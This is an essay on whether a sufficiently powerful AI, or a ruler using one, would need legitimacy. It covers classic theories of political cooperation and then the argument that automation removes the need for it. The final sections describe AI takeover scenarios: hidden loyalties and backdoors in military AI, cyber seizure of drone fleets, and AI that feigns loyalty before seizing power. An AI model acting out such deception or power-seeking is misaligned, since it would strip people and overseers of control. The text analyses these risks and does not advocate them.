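# Whether a Sufficiently Powerful AI Would Need Legitimacy

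## What legitimacy is and how it differs from fear, payment and habit

Social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among people subject to a power, that it has a right to rule. Rulers have had practical reasons to want that belief, since they need other people to fight, administer and work for them. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can refuse, and a ruler whose soldiers mostly refuse can do little to the crowd. Would a sufficiently powerful AI that used machines instead of soldiers still need anyone to believe it had a right to rule?

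Whether a sufficiently powerful AI would need legitimacy depends partly on why soldiers obey. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd may think that the government has the right to give such orders. He may also fear a court martial, want to keep his pay, or fire out of habit after months of drill. He may expect the rest of the line to fire whatever he does, or believe an officer's false claim that people in the crowd have guns. Any of these motives can produce cooperation, which means doing what a ruler needs done, for whatever reason. If the crowd goes home quietly, it only acquiesces, which means that it doesn't resist but gives no active help. An AI would need people to believe in its right to rule only if the other motives didn't produce enough cooperation.

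### Descriptive and normative legitimacy

Philosophers also use "legitimacy" to mean that a power has a right to rule, whether or not people believe it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this the normative concept of legitimacy, and calls the one about beliefs descriptive. Philosophers disagree about what gives a power this right. John Locke thought it came from the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz holds that a person has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by deciding for themselves. By Raz's test, an AI system that consistently gave people better directions than they could find alone would be closer to having a right to rule, even if nobody believed it had one. People also obey frauds they trust, who may have no such right.

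Only descriptive legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has the right to rule, can help someone gain power. A soldier may well fire because he believes his ruler has that right, even if the belief is false, but a right that nobody recognises will not make him fire. Governing fairly can win a ruler obedience, but it does so through what people come to believe.

A ruler may not be able to produce belief in its legitimacy at will. The political theorist David Beetham argued, against purely descriptive accounts, that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. Power must follow established rules, rulers and ruled must share a justification for those rules, and there must be some evidence that the ruled consent. A new ruler would find these conditions hard to meet with propaganda alone. Existing constitutions assume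 human rulers, so an AI that wanted legitimacy in Beetham's sense would probably have to act through a government that already had it, or wait for ideas about rightful rulers to change.

### Weber's account

Most empirical work on legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He distinguished it from *Herrschaft*, or "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. An armed robber who takes a wallet from a struggling victim has power, but imperative control requires at least some voluntary submission, meaning that those who obey have some interest of their own in obeying.

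Weber found three grounds on which people accept that someone has a right to command them:

- tradition, a belief in the sanctity of long-standing customs and in the status of those who rule under them;
- charisma, a devotion to the exceptional holiness, heroism or character of one person;
- legality, a belief that the rules are lawful and that people who hold office under them may give orders.

The grounds of legitimacy differ in what they allow a ruler to do. People obey an official only within the scope of the office. Custom binds a traditional chief as well as his subjects. A charismatic leader has to keep succeeding. Weber's example is the emperor of China, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a flood, a drought or a lost war.

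On this account, legitimacy matters to a ruler because it makes obedience more dependable. Weber held that an order people keep to from expediency is generally much less stable than one they keep to from custom, which is in turn much less stable than one they consider binding. He compared furniture movers with a civil servant. The movers all advertise when many leases expire because it pays them to, and they would stop if it no longer did. The civil servant comes to the office at a fixed hour partly because absence would bring trouble and partly because it would offend a sense of duty. That sense of duty is a reason to come in even on a day when self-interest would favour staying at home.

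Weber illustrated this generalisation but did not test it, and he limited it himself. A few pages earlier he observed that traders in a free market, each following their own interest, often behave far more regularly than people who follow norms they consider binding. The two claims are compatible because a market only requires traders to do what is already in their interest, while a ruler often orders people to do things that are not, such as firing on their neighbours. A sense of duty adds most to obedience when people are given orders like these.

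Weber applied the point above all to a ruler's staff. Custom, personal advantage, affection and ideals, even together, do not bind officials and soldiers reliably enough, so every system of authority also tries to cultivate belief in its legitimacy. Weber allowed that a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects if they are helpless and his guards share his interests against theirs, but what holds the guards to the ruler still matters a great deal. He also described a Bedouin chief who levies contributions from passing caravans and needs a following to enforce them. He added that a single individual could conceivably exercise this kind of control with no staff, though in 1922 this was only a theoretical curiosity.

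### Cooperation without legitimacy

Fear can make people feign belief convincingly. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen found that Syrians living under Hafez al-Assad's immense personality cult acted as if they revered him. Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, uses the Syrian case to distinguish supporting a regime from thinking it legitimate. Wedeen's Syrians supported the regime without thinking it legitimate, although acting as if they revered Assad made obedience a habit over time.

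According to the account Gerschewski draws from research on co-optation, payment keeps a dictator's inner circle loyal as long as the regime can provide spoils and policy concessions and the inner circle expects them to continue. Most rulers can afford this only for key people, but a ruler with vastly more wealth could pay more people.

Armies train soldiers to obey out of habit. Weber called this "discipline", the prompt and automatic obedience that comes from habituation. Recruits on a parade ground turn at a shout without thinking about who has the right to give the order.

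People may also obey because they expect everyone else to. In the economist Timur Kuran's explanation, the East European revolutions of 1989 were sudden because citizens hid their opposition while their neighbours seemed loyal, then showed it once enough others had. Drawing on Kuran's work, the political scientist Margaret Levi warns in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019) that people's beliefs about a regime's legitimacy become apparent only when they are actively overturning it.

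Someone can deceive people into doing what he wants without threatening or paying them. Applbaum's *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom* treats Edmund, a villain in *King Lear*, as a theorist of political legitimacy. Edmund forges a letter that frames his half-brother Edgar, the rightful heir to their father's earldom. Their father believes the letter and has Edgar hunted. He does what Edmund needs without ever thinking that Edmund has a right to command him.

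Lies can also create legitimacy. Weber classed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a charismatic leader while allowing that he might have been a deliberate swindler, because legitimacy in Weber's sense depends on how followers regard a leader. By the same reasoning, an AI would have legitimacy if it tricked people into believing it was their rightful ruler, but if it only tricked them into repairing its servers, it would have their cooperation without legitimacy.

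People can also act against a regime whose form of government they approve of. Gerschewski cross-tabulates what people believe about a regime with how they behave towards it, and one group consists of coup plotters who approve of the form of government but want to run it themselves. Another consists of conformists and careerists, who help the regime but have no view of it either way. Gerschewski leans towards counting them under legitimacy, while granting that indifference is not belief. That seems too generous, because if such people are numerous, including them makes legitimacy look far more common than any conviction about who has the right to rule.

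### Quasi-voluntary compliance

People can also obey from mixed motives. Levi calls one common mixture quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people obey willingly because they think the rules are fair and expect others to obey, and punishment is kept for the few who do not. The usual example is taxation, which is not fully voluntary because the law requires payment, but most people pay without being forced. In Levi's account, they pay because they feel obliged to and have confidence in the government, which it earns by keeping its promises, deciding by fair procedures and showing that it can and will punish free-riders. Some coercion therefore remains even where most people obey willingly, and willing taxpayers want it used against those who cheat.

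Levi separates trust in a government from belief in its legitimacy, and predicts a different kind of compliance from each combination. Someone who thinks a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate will obey only under coercion. Someone who thinks it trustworthy but not legitimate will obey if she believes it will make free-riders obey too. If she also thinks it legitimate, she will obey without coercion and without assurance that others will. A ruler who delivers good services but has no accepted right to rule can therefore get much willing obedience, as long as he keeps policing free-riders.

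The closest case in this research to the soldier's decision comes from Canada. In both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers and French-speaking Canadians resisted. Levi traces the resistance partly to distrust, because the federal government had broken promises about bilingual education and French speakers feared that officers would give orders only in English. She perhaps puts more weight on legitimacy. French speakers believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada, and that the government was therefore violating it by demanding their service abroad. The two groups lived under the same government and faced the same wars, which makes the comparison informative, but they also differed in much besides their opinion of the government.

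Statistical evidence is thinner. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, modelled legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey that leads to compliance, and looked for it in African survey data. They found signs of a virtuous circle in which trustworthy government creates a sense of obligation, and the resulting compliance strengthens government. But the surveys recorded people's stated willingness to pay taxes and did not measure whether they paid. Levi has since called the difficulty of testing her three predictions "overwhelming".

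### Whether legitimacy explains anything

Some political scientists would give up the concept of legitimacy. Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that it seems to explain political order only because people who appeal to it are relying on widely different, and often inconsistent, accounts of what produces obedience. He recommends that social scientists describe those mechanisms directly. Weber's types of legitimacy suggest how much the word can leave out. Even if we know that a soldier fired because he thought the regime legitimate, we need to know why he thought so to predict when he will refuse. A devotee of a victorious general may stop obeying after a run of defeats, an officer who believes in the constitution may stop when given an unlawful order, and a subject who reveres tradition may stop when the king breaks with custom.

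Research on how autocracies justify themselves offers a partial reply. Gerschewski addresses only a narrower complaint from Marquez's article, that observers can see legitimacy only when it is declining or gone, but his definition also bears on the larger one. He limits legitimacy to cases where people believe a ruler's claim to rule is justified and obey out of a sense of obligation. This excludes obedience out of fear or for profit. Legitimacy also differs from loyalty, because people can stay loyal to a regime they believe is in the wrong. To detect legitimacy, he proposes comparing what citizens think a good political order looks like, what the regime claims for itself, and how far citizens think the regime lives up to both. He would infer that people see an autocracy as legitimate only where these converge.

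It is hard to tell whether belief keeps autocrats in office, even though they behave as if opinion matters. Nazi Germany invested large sums in finding out what its people really thought, but a dictator who surveys opinion may be looking for enemies. Gerschewski reports a wider argument that rulers seek popular support because repression is costly in the long run and can provoke protest. Protest is also ambiguous evidence, since it tends to break out when legitimacy and repression decline together. People under a dictatorship have good reason to lie to pollsters, too. Gerschewski lists isolating the effect of legitimacy among the field's unsolved problems.

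Marquez's advice is sound even for someone who keeps using the word "legitimacy". The word can refer only to the felt obligation to obey a rightful ruler, with fear, payment, habit, expectation and deception considered separately. We can then ask whether an AI needs human cooperation at all, as an old tradition in political thought says every ruler does, and whether it needs legitimacy to get that cooperation. An AI that could not run without power-station workers might pay them, frighten them or lie to them. Whether that would be enough depends on how long it needed them and how much harm they could do by refusing. An AI that needed no human help would not need legitimacy for that purpose.

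## The claim that every ruler depends on cooperation, and its exceptions

Around 1548 a French law student named Étienne de La Boétie asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a million people obey one man who may be weaker and more cowardly than any of them. He answered that the man has only the power they give him. A tyrant has just two eyes and two hands, so he needs some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie wrote, because a tyrant will fall without being attacked if people stop supporting him.

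He did not think this was true of every ruler. People sometimes have to yield to greater force, he wrote, and it is no surprise when a nation obeys after losing a war, as Athens did under the Thirty Tyrants. He was puzzled by obedience where no such force existed, and attributed much of it to habit, since people born under a tyrant think their condition natural. His argument also assumes that the tyrant has an ordinary human body. A ruler with cameras and armed drones would have eyes and arms that no subject had lent him, provided he didn't need subjects to build and run the machines.

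### Hume on opinion

The Scottish philosopher David Hume tightened the argument in the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he reasoned that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed outnumber them and so always have force on their side. He applied this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects against their will, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion.

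Hume's "opinion" covers more than legitimacy. It includes belief in the rulers' right to power, belief in people's right to their property, and what he called opinion of interest, the sense that government is useful and that the present one is as good as any other people could easily set up. A mamluk who guarded the sultan only because he expected a replacement to be no better would have an opinion of interest but no view about the sultan's right to rule. So even if every government rests on opinion, as Hume claimed, some might survive without legitimacy.

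Hume thought the sultan could not simply frighten his mamluks into obeying, because one man's strength reaches only a short way. Anyone who fears a tyrant really fears the people who would carry out his orders, so the tyrant's power to frighten us rests either on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". If presumed opinion is enough, real belief is even less necessary. Every mamluk could privately despise the sultan and still obey because he expected the others to obey, much as Kuran's East Europeans kept quiet before 1989. But the argument works only if the enforcers are people, because someone facing an armed machine has reason to fear it whatever anyone thinks of its owner.

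### Sharp's six sources of power

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent action, turned the old idea into a method for bringing governments down. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources in society:

- authority, or how far subjects accept the rulers' right to command them;
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help, and how they organise;
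- skills and knowledge, which officials and technicians can withhold by refusing to work or by working badly;
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a common ideology;
- material resources, including money, raw materials and transport, which strikes and boycotts can cut off;
- sanctions, the punishments available to rulers, which shrink if munitions workers strike or soldiers mutiny.

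Legitimacy comes first on this list. It matters to Sharp largely because people who reject a ruler's right to command begin to restrict or refuse their cooperation, and the ruler then loses access to the other sources.

Rulers can respond with force, but Sharp gave two reasons why it may fail. The first is Hume's point about the mamluks, that the people who inflict the punishments need something other than punishment to hold them together. The second is that punishment works only if it makes people willing to obey again. Strikers may hold out, as soldiers do under fire, and a government that jails striking rail workers still has no one to run the trains. The second reason assumes that the ruler wants something from the people he punishes. If he only wants protesters off a road, imprisoning them is enough.

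Koen Koch, a Dutch critic of nonviolent defence, objected in 1984 that modern states concentrate so much power in their own institutions that losing popular support would hardly weaken their rulers. Martin (1989) replies in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that Koch has misunderstood Sharp's theory, because Sharp would count police officers, soldiers and other state employees among the people whose consent a ruler needs. That is a good reply as long as people staff the state, but if machines did the work of the police, the army and the civil service, Koch's objection would stand.

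Martin objects that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects and leaves out much of what shapes their relations, including technology. For example, communities that can feed and shelter themselves with little outside help can hold out longer against an aggressor. Subjects also depend on rulers, and a strike puts pressure on a ruler only if the strikers can bear it long enough.

### Arendt's robot soldiers

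The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that theorists of both left and right had confused power with violence. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, used "power" for what people have when they act together. Power in this sense always needs numbers. Violence needs implements, and up to a point it can manage without numbers. A robber with a gun gets instant obedience from his victim, which in Arendt's terms is violence without power. (Weber would have said that the robber has power, so the two writers disagree less than their vocabularies suggest.)

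Arendt argued that governments need power to use violence, because somebody has to fire the weapons. States have always had far better arms than rebels, yet revolutions succeed. The state's advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Arendt's extreme case was slavery. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept them down more through organised solidarity with one another than through superior weapons. She concluded that no government has ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and informers.

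Arendt allowed that one invention, robot soldiers, could change this. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She had in mind a 1968 article by M. W. Thring, cited earlier in the essay, which predicted that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Thring was wrong about the date, but Arendt's point about what robot soldiers would make possible does not depend on when they arrive, and she kept the remark in her book *On Violence*.

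Arendt stated an early version of the automation argument, that an agent with automated enforcement and production could ignore legitimacy because legitimacy matters only as a way to secure human cooperation. Unlike the versions people now make about AI, hers has a human controlling the robots with a button, and the robots only fight. The second difference matters more, because destroying people doesn't get them to work. Arendt held that violence can destroy power but can never create it. She thought the best explanation for the Soviet Union's retreat from Stalinism was that its own officials realised more terror would paralyse the country. Robot soldiers would not have solved that problem, because the country still needed people to mine coal. To escape dependence on cooperation altogether, a ruler would need to automate production as well.

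In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz of Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center applies Arendt's remark to drones and concedes that people must still build, program and maintain them. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. He gives no evidence for this, though it is plausible, since a soldier sees the crowd he is about to fire on and an electrician repairing a motor does not. If Berkowitz is right, automating enforcement would remove the people most likely to refuse orders well before it removed everyone who could refuse.

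### Rulers who do not need the people they rule

Sharp's critics have proposed exceptions to his theory that don't involve robots. Lipsitz and Kritzer (1975), in *Unconventional Approaches to Conflict Resolution*, reviewed his work and named two forms of power that might need no consent or obedience. McGuinness (1993) took up both in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, arguing that men's power over women doesn't rest on women's consent.

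In the first case, a ruler wants land or resources and doesn't need the people living there. If there are few of them, he can drive them out or kill them. In the second, an occupier has enough people of its own to outnumber the inhabitants, so it can control even a densely populated country without their help.

Lipsitz and Kritzer cited Norway in the Second World War as evidence about numbers, counting one occupying soldier for every ten inhabitants. The example doesn't fit the exception very well, because the Germans were heavily outnumbered and also had the help of a Norwegian collaborator, Vidkun Quisling. Arendt wrote that invaders immediately try to set up "Quisling governments" because ruling without any native support is so difficult. Norway shows that an occupier can hold a country with far fewer soldiers than inhabitants, but not that it can do so without local help.

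The exception about territory has stronger support. When a group of peace researchers discussed the article with McGuinness, Howard Clark brought up Kosovo, where Albanians made up about 90 per cent of the population and were refusing to cooperate with Serbian rulers who did not need their cooperation. Walter Stein added that ethnic cleansing becomes a logical method for an aggressor who wants only territory, and that its victims cannot stop it by withdrawing their consent. He contrasted this with the Cold War, when planners of nonviolent defence could assume that a Soviet invader would want converts and so would have some reason not to behave abominably. Michael Randle, who defended much of Sharp's theory, agreed that non-cooperation alone would not be enough against an oppressor who did not need cooperation.

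Part of the theory survives these cases. As McGuinness notes, an invader still needs its own soldiers to march, so it still depends on somebody. But Sharp's readers want to know whether a people can bring down its ruler by refusing to cooperate, and that can work only if the ruler depends on the people who refuse.

Dependence can also change with what a ruler wants. De Roose (1989), in *Need Military Aggressors Kill People?*, imagined an invader that avoids killing anyone and pays for its occupation by shipping out machines, consumer goods and natural resources on its own transport. Strikes would barely affect it, because it takes what already exists. The inhabitants could destroy their goods first, but they don't know which goods it will take, and destroying everything would ruin them. If farmers stopped growing food, their neighbours would suffer far more than the troops. De Roose thought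 the inhabitants would regain some leverage if the invader stopped plundering and began to live off their labour, because strikes and boycotts could then hurt it, and it might have to negotiate.

De Roose's thought experiment about an invader shows what automated production would change. Plunder eventually runs out, so a human conqueror who wants a steady income has to keep people working. An AI that could run mines, farms and factories with machines could have that income without workers, and would never have to make the concessions De Roose expected from his invader.

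### Dependence and ruthlessness

A more familiar objection to nonviolent resistance is that it works only against decent opponents. Arendt, for example, wrote that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England, the result would have been "massacre and submission". In *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent*, the political scientist Ralph Summy (1994) argued instead that a nonviolent strategy can succeed against even the cruellest oppressor if he depends on the resisters in some way, but is doomed if they cannot establish any such dependence.

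Summy recognised two kinds of dependence. One rests on the opponent's self-interest, as when a factory owner needs workers. The other rests on what he called the opponent's sense of "self in the other", meaning that the opponent sees the resisters as fellow human beings and cannot treat them as objects without some harm to himself. A ruler who needs nothing from a group can treat it as brutally as one who considers it subhuman, and in the worst cases both conditions often hold.

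Summy relied on a theory of power and historical cases, not on the statistical comparisons of campaigns that other researchers have since made. He probably goes too far if he means that ruthlessness makes no difference. A ruler who will shoot strikers can make a strike much harder to sustain, so the strikers may give up before the ruler feels the loss of their work. But his argument does explain why cruelty alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a ruler is. An extremely cruel plantation owner may still go bankrupt if nobody picks the cotton. A mild government that wants to empty a valley for a reservoir can ignore a strike by the people who live there.

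### Reaching a ruler through third parties

People with no leverage over a ruler may have leverage over others whom the ruler needs. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called this the "great chain of nonviolence" in *Principles of Nonviolent Action* (1989). It is the main reply to the exceptions from defenders of the cooperation thesis.

Sharp described how inhabitants can weaken a foreign occupier even when it draws most of its administrators and enforcers from outside the country. The inhabitants cannot withdraw those people's labour themselves. But if the occupier brutalises people who stay peaceful, its own troops and citizens may begin to doubt that what they are doing is just, and some may refuse to go on. Outside governments may also apply economic pressure. Sharp called this "political jiu-jitsu" because it turns the force of the repression against the ruler who ordered it.

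Vietnam is Summy's example of such a chain. The American government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists or the people they led, so it had nothing to lose if they refused to cooperate. It did depend on American voters, on an army fit to fight and on a younger middle-class generation that accepted its values. Draft resisters, antiwar campaigners and disaffected soldiers could deny it these, and Summy credits them with forcing the withdrawal. He doubted that compassion for the two million Vietnamese dead was their motive, but the chain doesn't require compassion, since a student who avoided the draft only to save his own life still deprived the army of a soldier.

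Vietnam is a poor test of nonviolent influence, however, because the Vietnamese were also fighting, which is why the United States needed the draft that American students resisted. A 1953 strike in a Soviet labour camp at Vorkuta, which Summy also discusses, is a better test. In his telling, the prisoners won the sympathy of their Russian guards, who smuggled in supplies and spread leaflets between the camps. The authorities then broke this link between the prisoners and the state by bringing in soldiers who did not speak Russian and so couldn't talk with the prisoners. The strike eventually collapsed, though the prisoners won some of their demands.

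Even where a chain links people to outsiders who could stop a ruler, they cannot count on those outsiders wanting to help. De Roose warned that an invaded country should not rely on foreign help. International sanctions have a poor record, and a powerful invader's allies may condone what it does. If the invader avoids bloodshed, there may be no outcry to make other countries act, and some will blame the victim for having had no army.

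### A ruler that depends on no human

Suppose an AI's machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. The people it ruled might persuade engineers, soldiers and foreign governments to join them, but this chain of influence works only if it reaches someone whose help the ruler needs. In the Vietnam War, it reached voters and conscripts. Under a self-sufficient AI, it would reach nobody who supplied anything the AI used.

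The same follows from Sharp's list. Machines would provide the AI's labour, skills, materials and means of punishment. People could still deny it authority and stop obeying it out of habit, but on Sharp's account this weakens a ruler by leading people to withhold those four things. Political jiu-jitsu would fail too, unless the machines carrying out the repression could come to doubt that it was just.

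People might still influence such an AI if it cared about them. This resembles Summy's second kind of dependence and what Sharp called conversion, in which an opponent comes to accept that the resisters' goals are good. Sharp thought conversion happened only occasionally among human opponents. An AI that already valued human welfare might need no converting, and one that wanted to rule only with people's approval would want legitimacy for its own sake. In both cases the AI's values would protect people, and their ability to refuse would add little protection.

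"Dependence" is more useful as a word for what a ruler would lose if people stopped helping it, with what the ruler cares about treated as a separate question. If the word were stretched to cover these cases, so that an AI that values approval counted as depending on it, the claim that people have leverage only over rulers who depend on them would be close to a tautology.

People who provide nothing a ruler wants can still do damage, for example by cutting its power lines. An AI might prefer that they accept its rule because suppressing them would take resources. Legitimacy would then help the AI gain their acquiescence, and its value would depend on how much harm they could do and how easily the AI could prevent it. The third parties could also be other AI systems, which might have something the ruler needed and might care how it treated people.

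La Boétie and Sharp were right that rulers have needed other people, but only because the rulers they knew had no other way to get their work done. The cooperation thesis holds up in a narrower form. Refusing to believe in a ruler's right to rule gives people leverage only if the ruler depends on them or on someone they can influence.

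## The argument that automation makes legitimacy unnecessary

If refusing to cooperate gives people leverage only over rulers who depend on them, a ruler who could replace them all with machines would have little to fear from their refusal. Arendt's remark about robot soldiers covered the army and left out the economy. The full automation argument covers both. It has four premises:

1. Legitimacy helps someone hold power only by securing human cooperation.
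2. A ruler needs that cooperation for enforcement, administration and production.
3. Advanced AI can replace people in all three.
4. The ruler does not have to win over the replacements.

It follows that an agent with sufficiently advanced AI could hold power without legitimacy. The agent could be a human dictator who commands the machines or an AI that rules on its own behalf. Recent versions of the argument mostly concern human dictators and governments.

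### Coups without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. Like Sharp, they start from the premise that rulers rely on other people, which spreads power through society. AI that surpassed top human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace soldiers, civil servants and workers with "singularly loyal" systems, which would unwaveringly obey one person or a small group.

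They worry most about the army. In a mature democracy, soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone plotting a coup has trouble finding recruits. Soldiers' belief in legitimacy thus protects the existing government. An automated army would have whatever loyalties its designers gave it.

A plotter might not need the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed when soldiers come to expect them to, because everyone wants to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated force would be enough if it were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

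After a successful coup, the plotters still have to govern the country. Davidson says the soldiers who had taken power in Ghana eventually handed it back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. With powerful enough AI, they might have replaced the people who wouldn't work with them. According to Forethought's report, strikes and civil disobedience might fail for the same reason, and a leader could later replace even the allies who had helped him take power. An ally who foresaw this would have good reason to refuse to help while the leader still needed him. But he might also expect the coup to succeed without him, and join it for fear of being on the losing side.

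### States that stop needing their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a coup. They argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labour, taxes and military service. Governments paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers.

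AI would weaken each of these ties. A government that taxed the profits of AI systems would have less reason to care whether its citizens were productive. Automated police would not refuse orders, and could detect unrest before it became dangerous. If AI systems drafted laws and decided cases, the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI. Governments would adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival states, and citizens would lose influence as a result, even if no official wanted that.

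In the milder of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve. Citizens could easily go on believing that such a state had a right to rule them, even as it stopped responding to what they wanted. So under the automation argument, automated governments may still have plenty of legitimacy, but their citizens could no longer get anything by threatening to withdraw it.

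Every state so far has depended on people, so it is hard to test how much of states' good behaviour is due to that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about social systems in general. Their closest comparison is with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so.

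### Where the premises could fail

The first premise leaves out acquiescence. People who accept a ruler's right to govern are less likely to sabotage his mines, for example, even if they do no work for him. Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 forum essay about how military technology affects democracy, argued about this. One side held that a ruler needs no legitimacy if his robots can secure the mines and other resources needed to make more robots. The other replied that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone nearby.

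That objection shows that the first premise is too strong, but it may not show that a ruler needs legitimacy. Stopping saboteurs is a form of enforcement, so a ruler whose machines were good enough at it could still hold power without anyone's approval. Legitimacy would still reduce what he had to spend on guards. Foreign governments or other AI systems might also deal more readily with a ruler they thought legitimate.

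The second premise fails if rulers need people for something besides enforcement, administration and production. They might need them as customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and a company with no customers goes bankrupt. But a ruler who controls the mines, factories and power stations can use their output directly. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity serves AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure. Such an economy could grow for a long time without selling anything to people.

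AI might also replace the informers and loyal officials rulers have relied on to tell them what their subjects are thinking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects that powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and find pockets of disloyalty as they form. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has an obvious interest in how people see the technology, but this prediction is fairly modest, because much of what informers do is listen and pass on what they hear.

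A single missing skill could make the third premise false. A ruler with robot soldiers, robot farmers and software for clerks would still depend on human electricians if his robots couldn't repair a transformer. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. The range of tasks matters more than the price, because a ruler can tolerate expensive robots more easily than a power cut nobody can fix. He can also tolerate poor work, since a robot that farms half as well as a person is good enough if he has land to spare. When machines could do all the necessary work is a separate question.

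AI developers can do most about the fourth premise, because they decide how the replacements behave. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders commandos to assassinate a rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and might go to prison if they obeyed. An "AI henchman" wouldn't fear prison. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, warns that government AI agents may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders unless their designers make them follow the law. A ruler couldn't frighten AI agents into obeying either, so he would have to rely entirely on how their makers had trained them.

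AI developers could train their systems to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether the people seeking it are acting openly.

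A ruler whose soldiers were machines like this would again have to justify his rule, this time to the machines. They would judge his normative legitimacy, meaning whether he had a right to rule, so popularity alone might not satisfy them. But a document that sets out how a company wants its AI to behave does not prove that the AI will behave that way under pressure. A determined ruler could also buy from a less scrupulous company or train his own model. The fourth premise would be false only if he could not get an obedient AI able to do the work, or if machines that refused could stop the ones that obeyed. Forethought aims at something like the second possibility when it recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

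### A state that replaces its people

Suppose an island state called Velland has 300,000 inhabitants. Its president employs 2,000 soldiers and police and 5,000 clerks. Most other adults work in the copper mine, the port, the power station or on farms. The president cancels an election, and a crowd fills the main square. Almost anyone can refuse to help him. The soldiers can decline to clear the square, the clerks can lose the arrest warrants, and the miners can stop digging the copper that pays for everything else.

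The president replaces the soldiers with armed drones, so he can now clear the square whatever the soldiers think. The clerks can still lose warrants and leak his plans, and the miners can still strike. He could imprison the strikers, but the mine would stay idle. The technicians who maintain the drones can refuse to work too, and there may be only a few dozen of them, so he will probably pay them very well.

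Next the president replaces the clerks with software that collects taxes, pays suppliers and issues warrants. Warrants no longer go missing, and the software can pick out strike organisers from their phone records. The miners, dockers, farmers and technicians can still refuse to work. A strike is harder to organise, but it would do him as much damage as before.

Then robots take over the mine, the port, the power station and the farms. Most islanders now have no work to withhold. The engineers who repair the robots can still refuse, and so can the foreign companies that sell Velland chips and spare parts. If the president later acquires machines that make their own parts and do their own repairs, no one will be able to hurt him by refusing to work. People could still blow up a pipeline, but they would have to get past the drones, which is harder than staying at home on strike.

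The order of automation matters. If the president had automated the mine first, the miners would have lost their leverage, but he would still have needed soldiers to clear the square. Those soldiers might also have realized that a mine that could run without miners was worth seizing for themselves.

### When the AI is the ruler

By the end, Velland's president depends entirely on his machines and no longer on his people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways someone might take over an automated army, including backdoors, instructions that insiders slip in, and cyberattacks. A cyberattack would be especially attractive to an enemy, because it could disable the army or even give the enemy control of it. An attacker could take over every drone with the same software flaw in the same minute, whereas human soldiers tend to change sides a unit at a time.

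Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional official who runs the American government's AI project. He has his AI systems hide a loyalty to him in every system they design, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House, even though the president legally commands them.

The AI systems might also be loyal to nobody. Forethought allows that people could stage a coup with AI that only pretended to share their goals, and that the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. Davidson said on AXRP that a president who wrongly trusted such a system with his army would be laying the groundwork for an AI takeover. Automation would free the president from having to convince his soldiers, but he would have to be right that the AI was loyal to him, and his popularity would not make it so.

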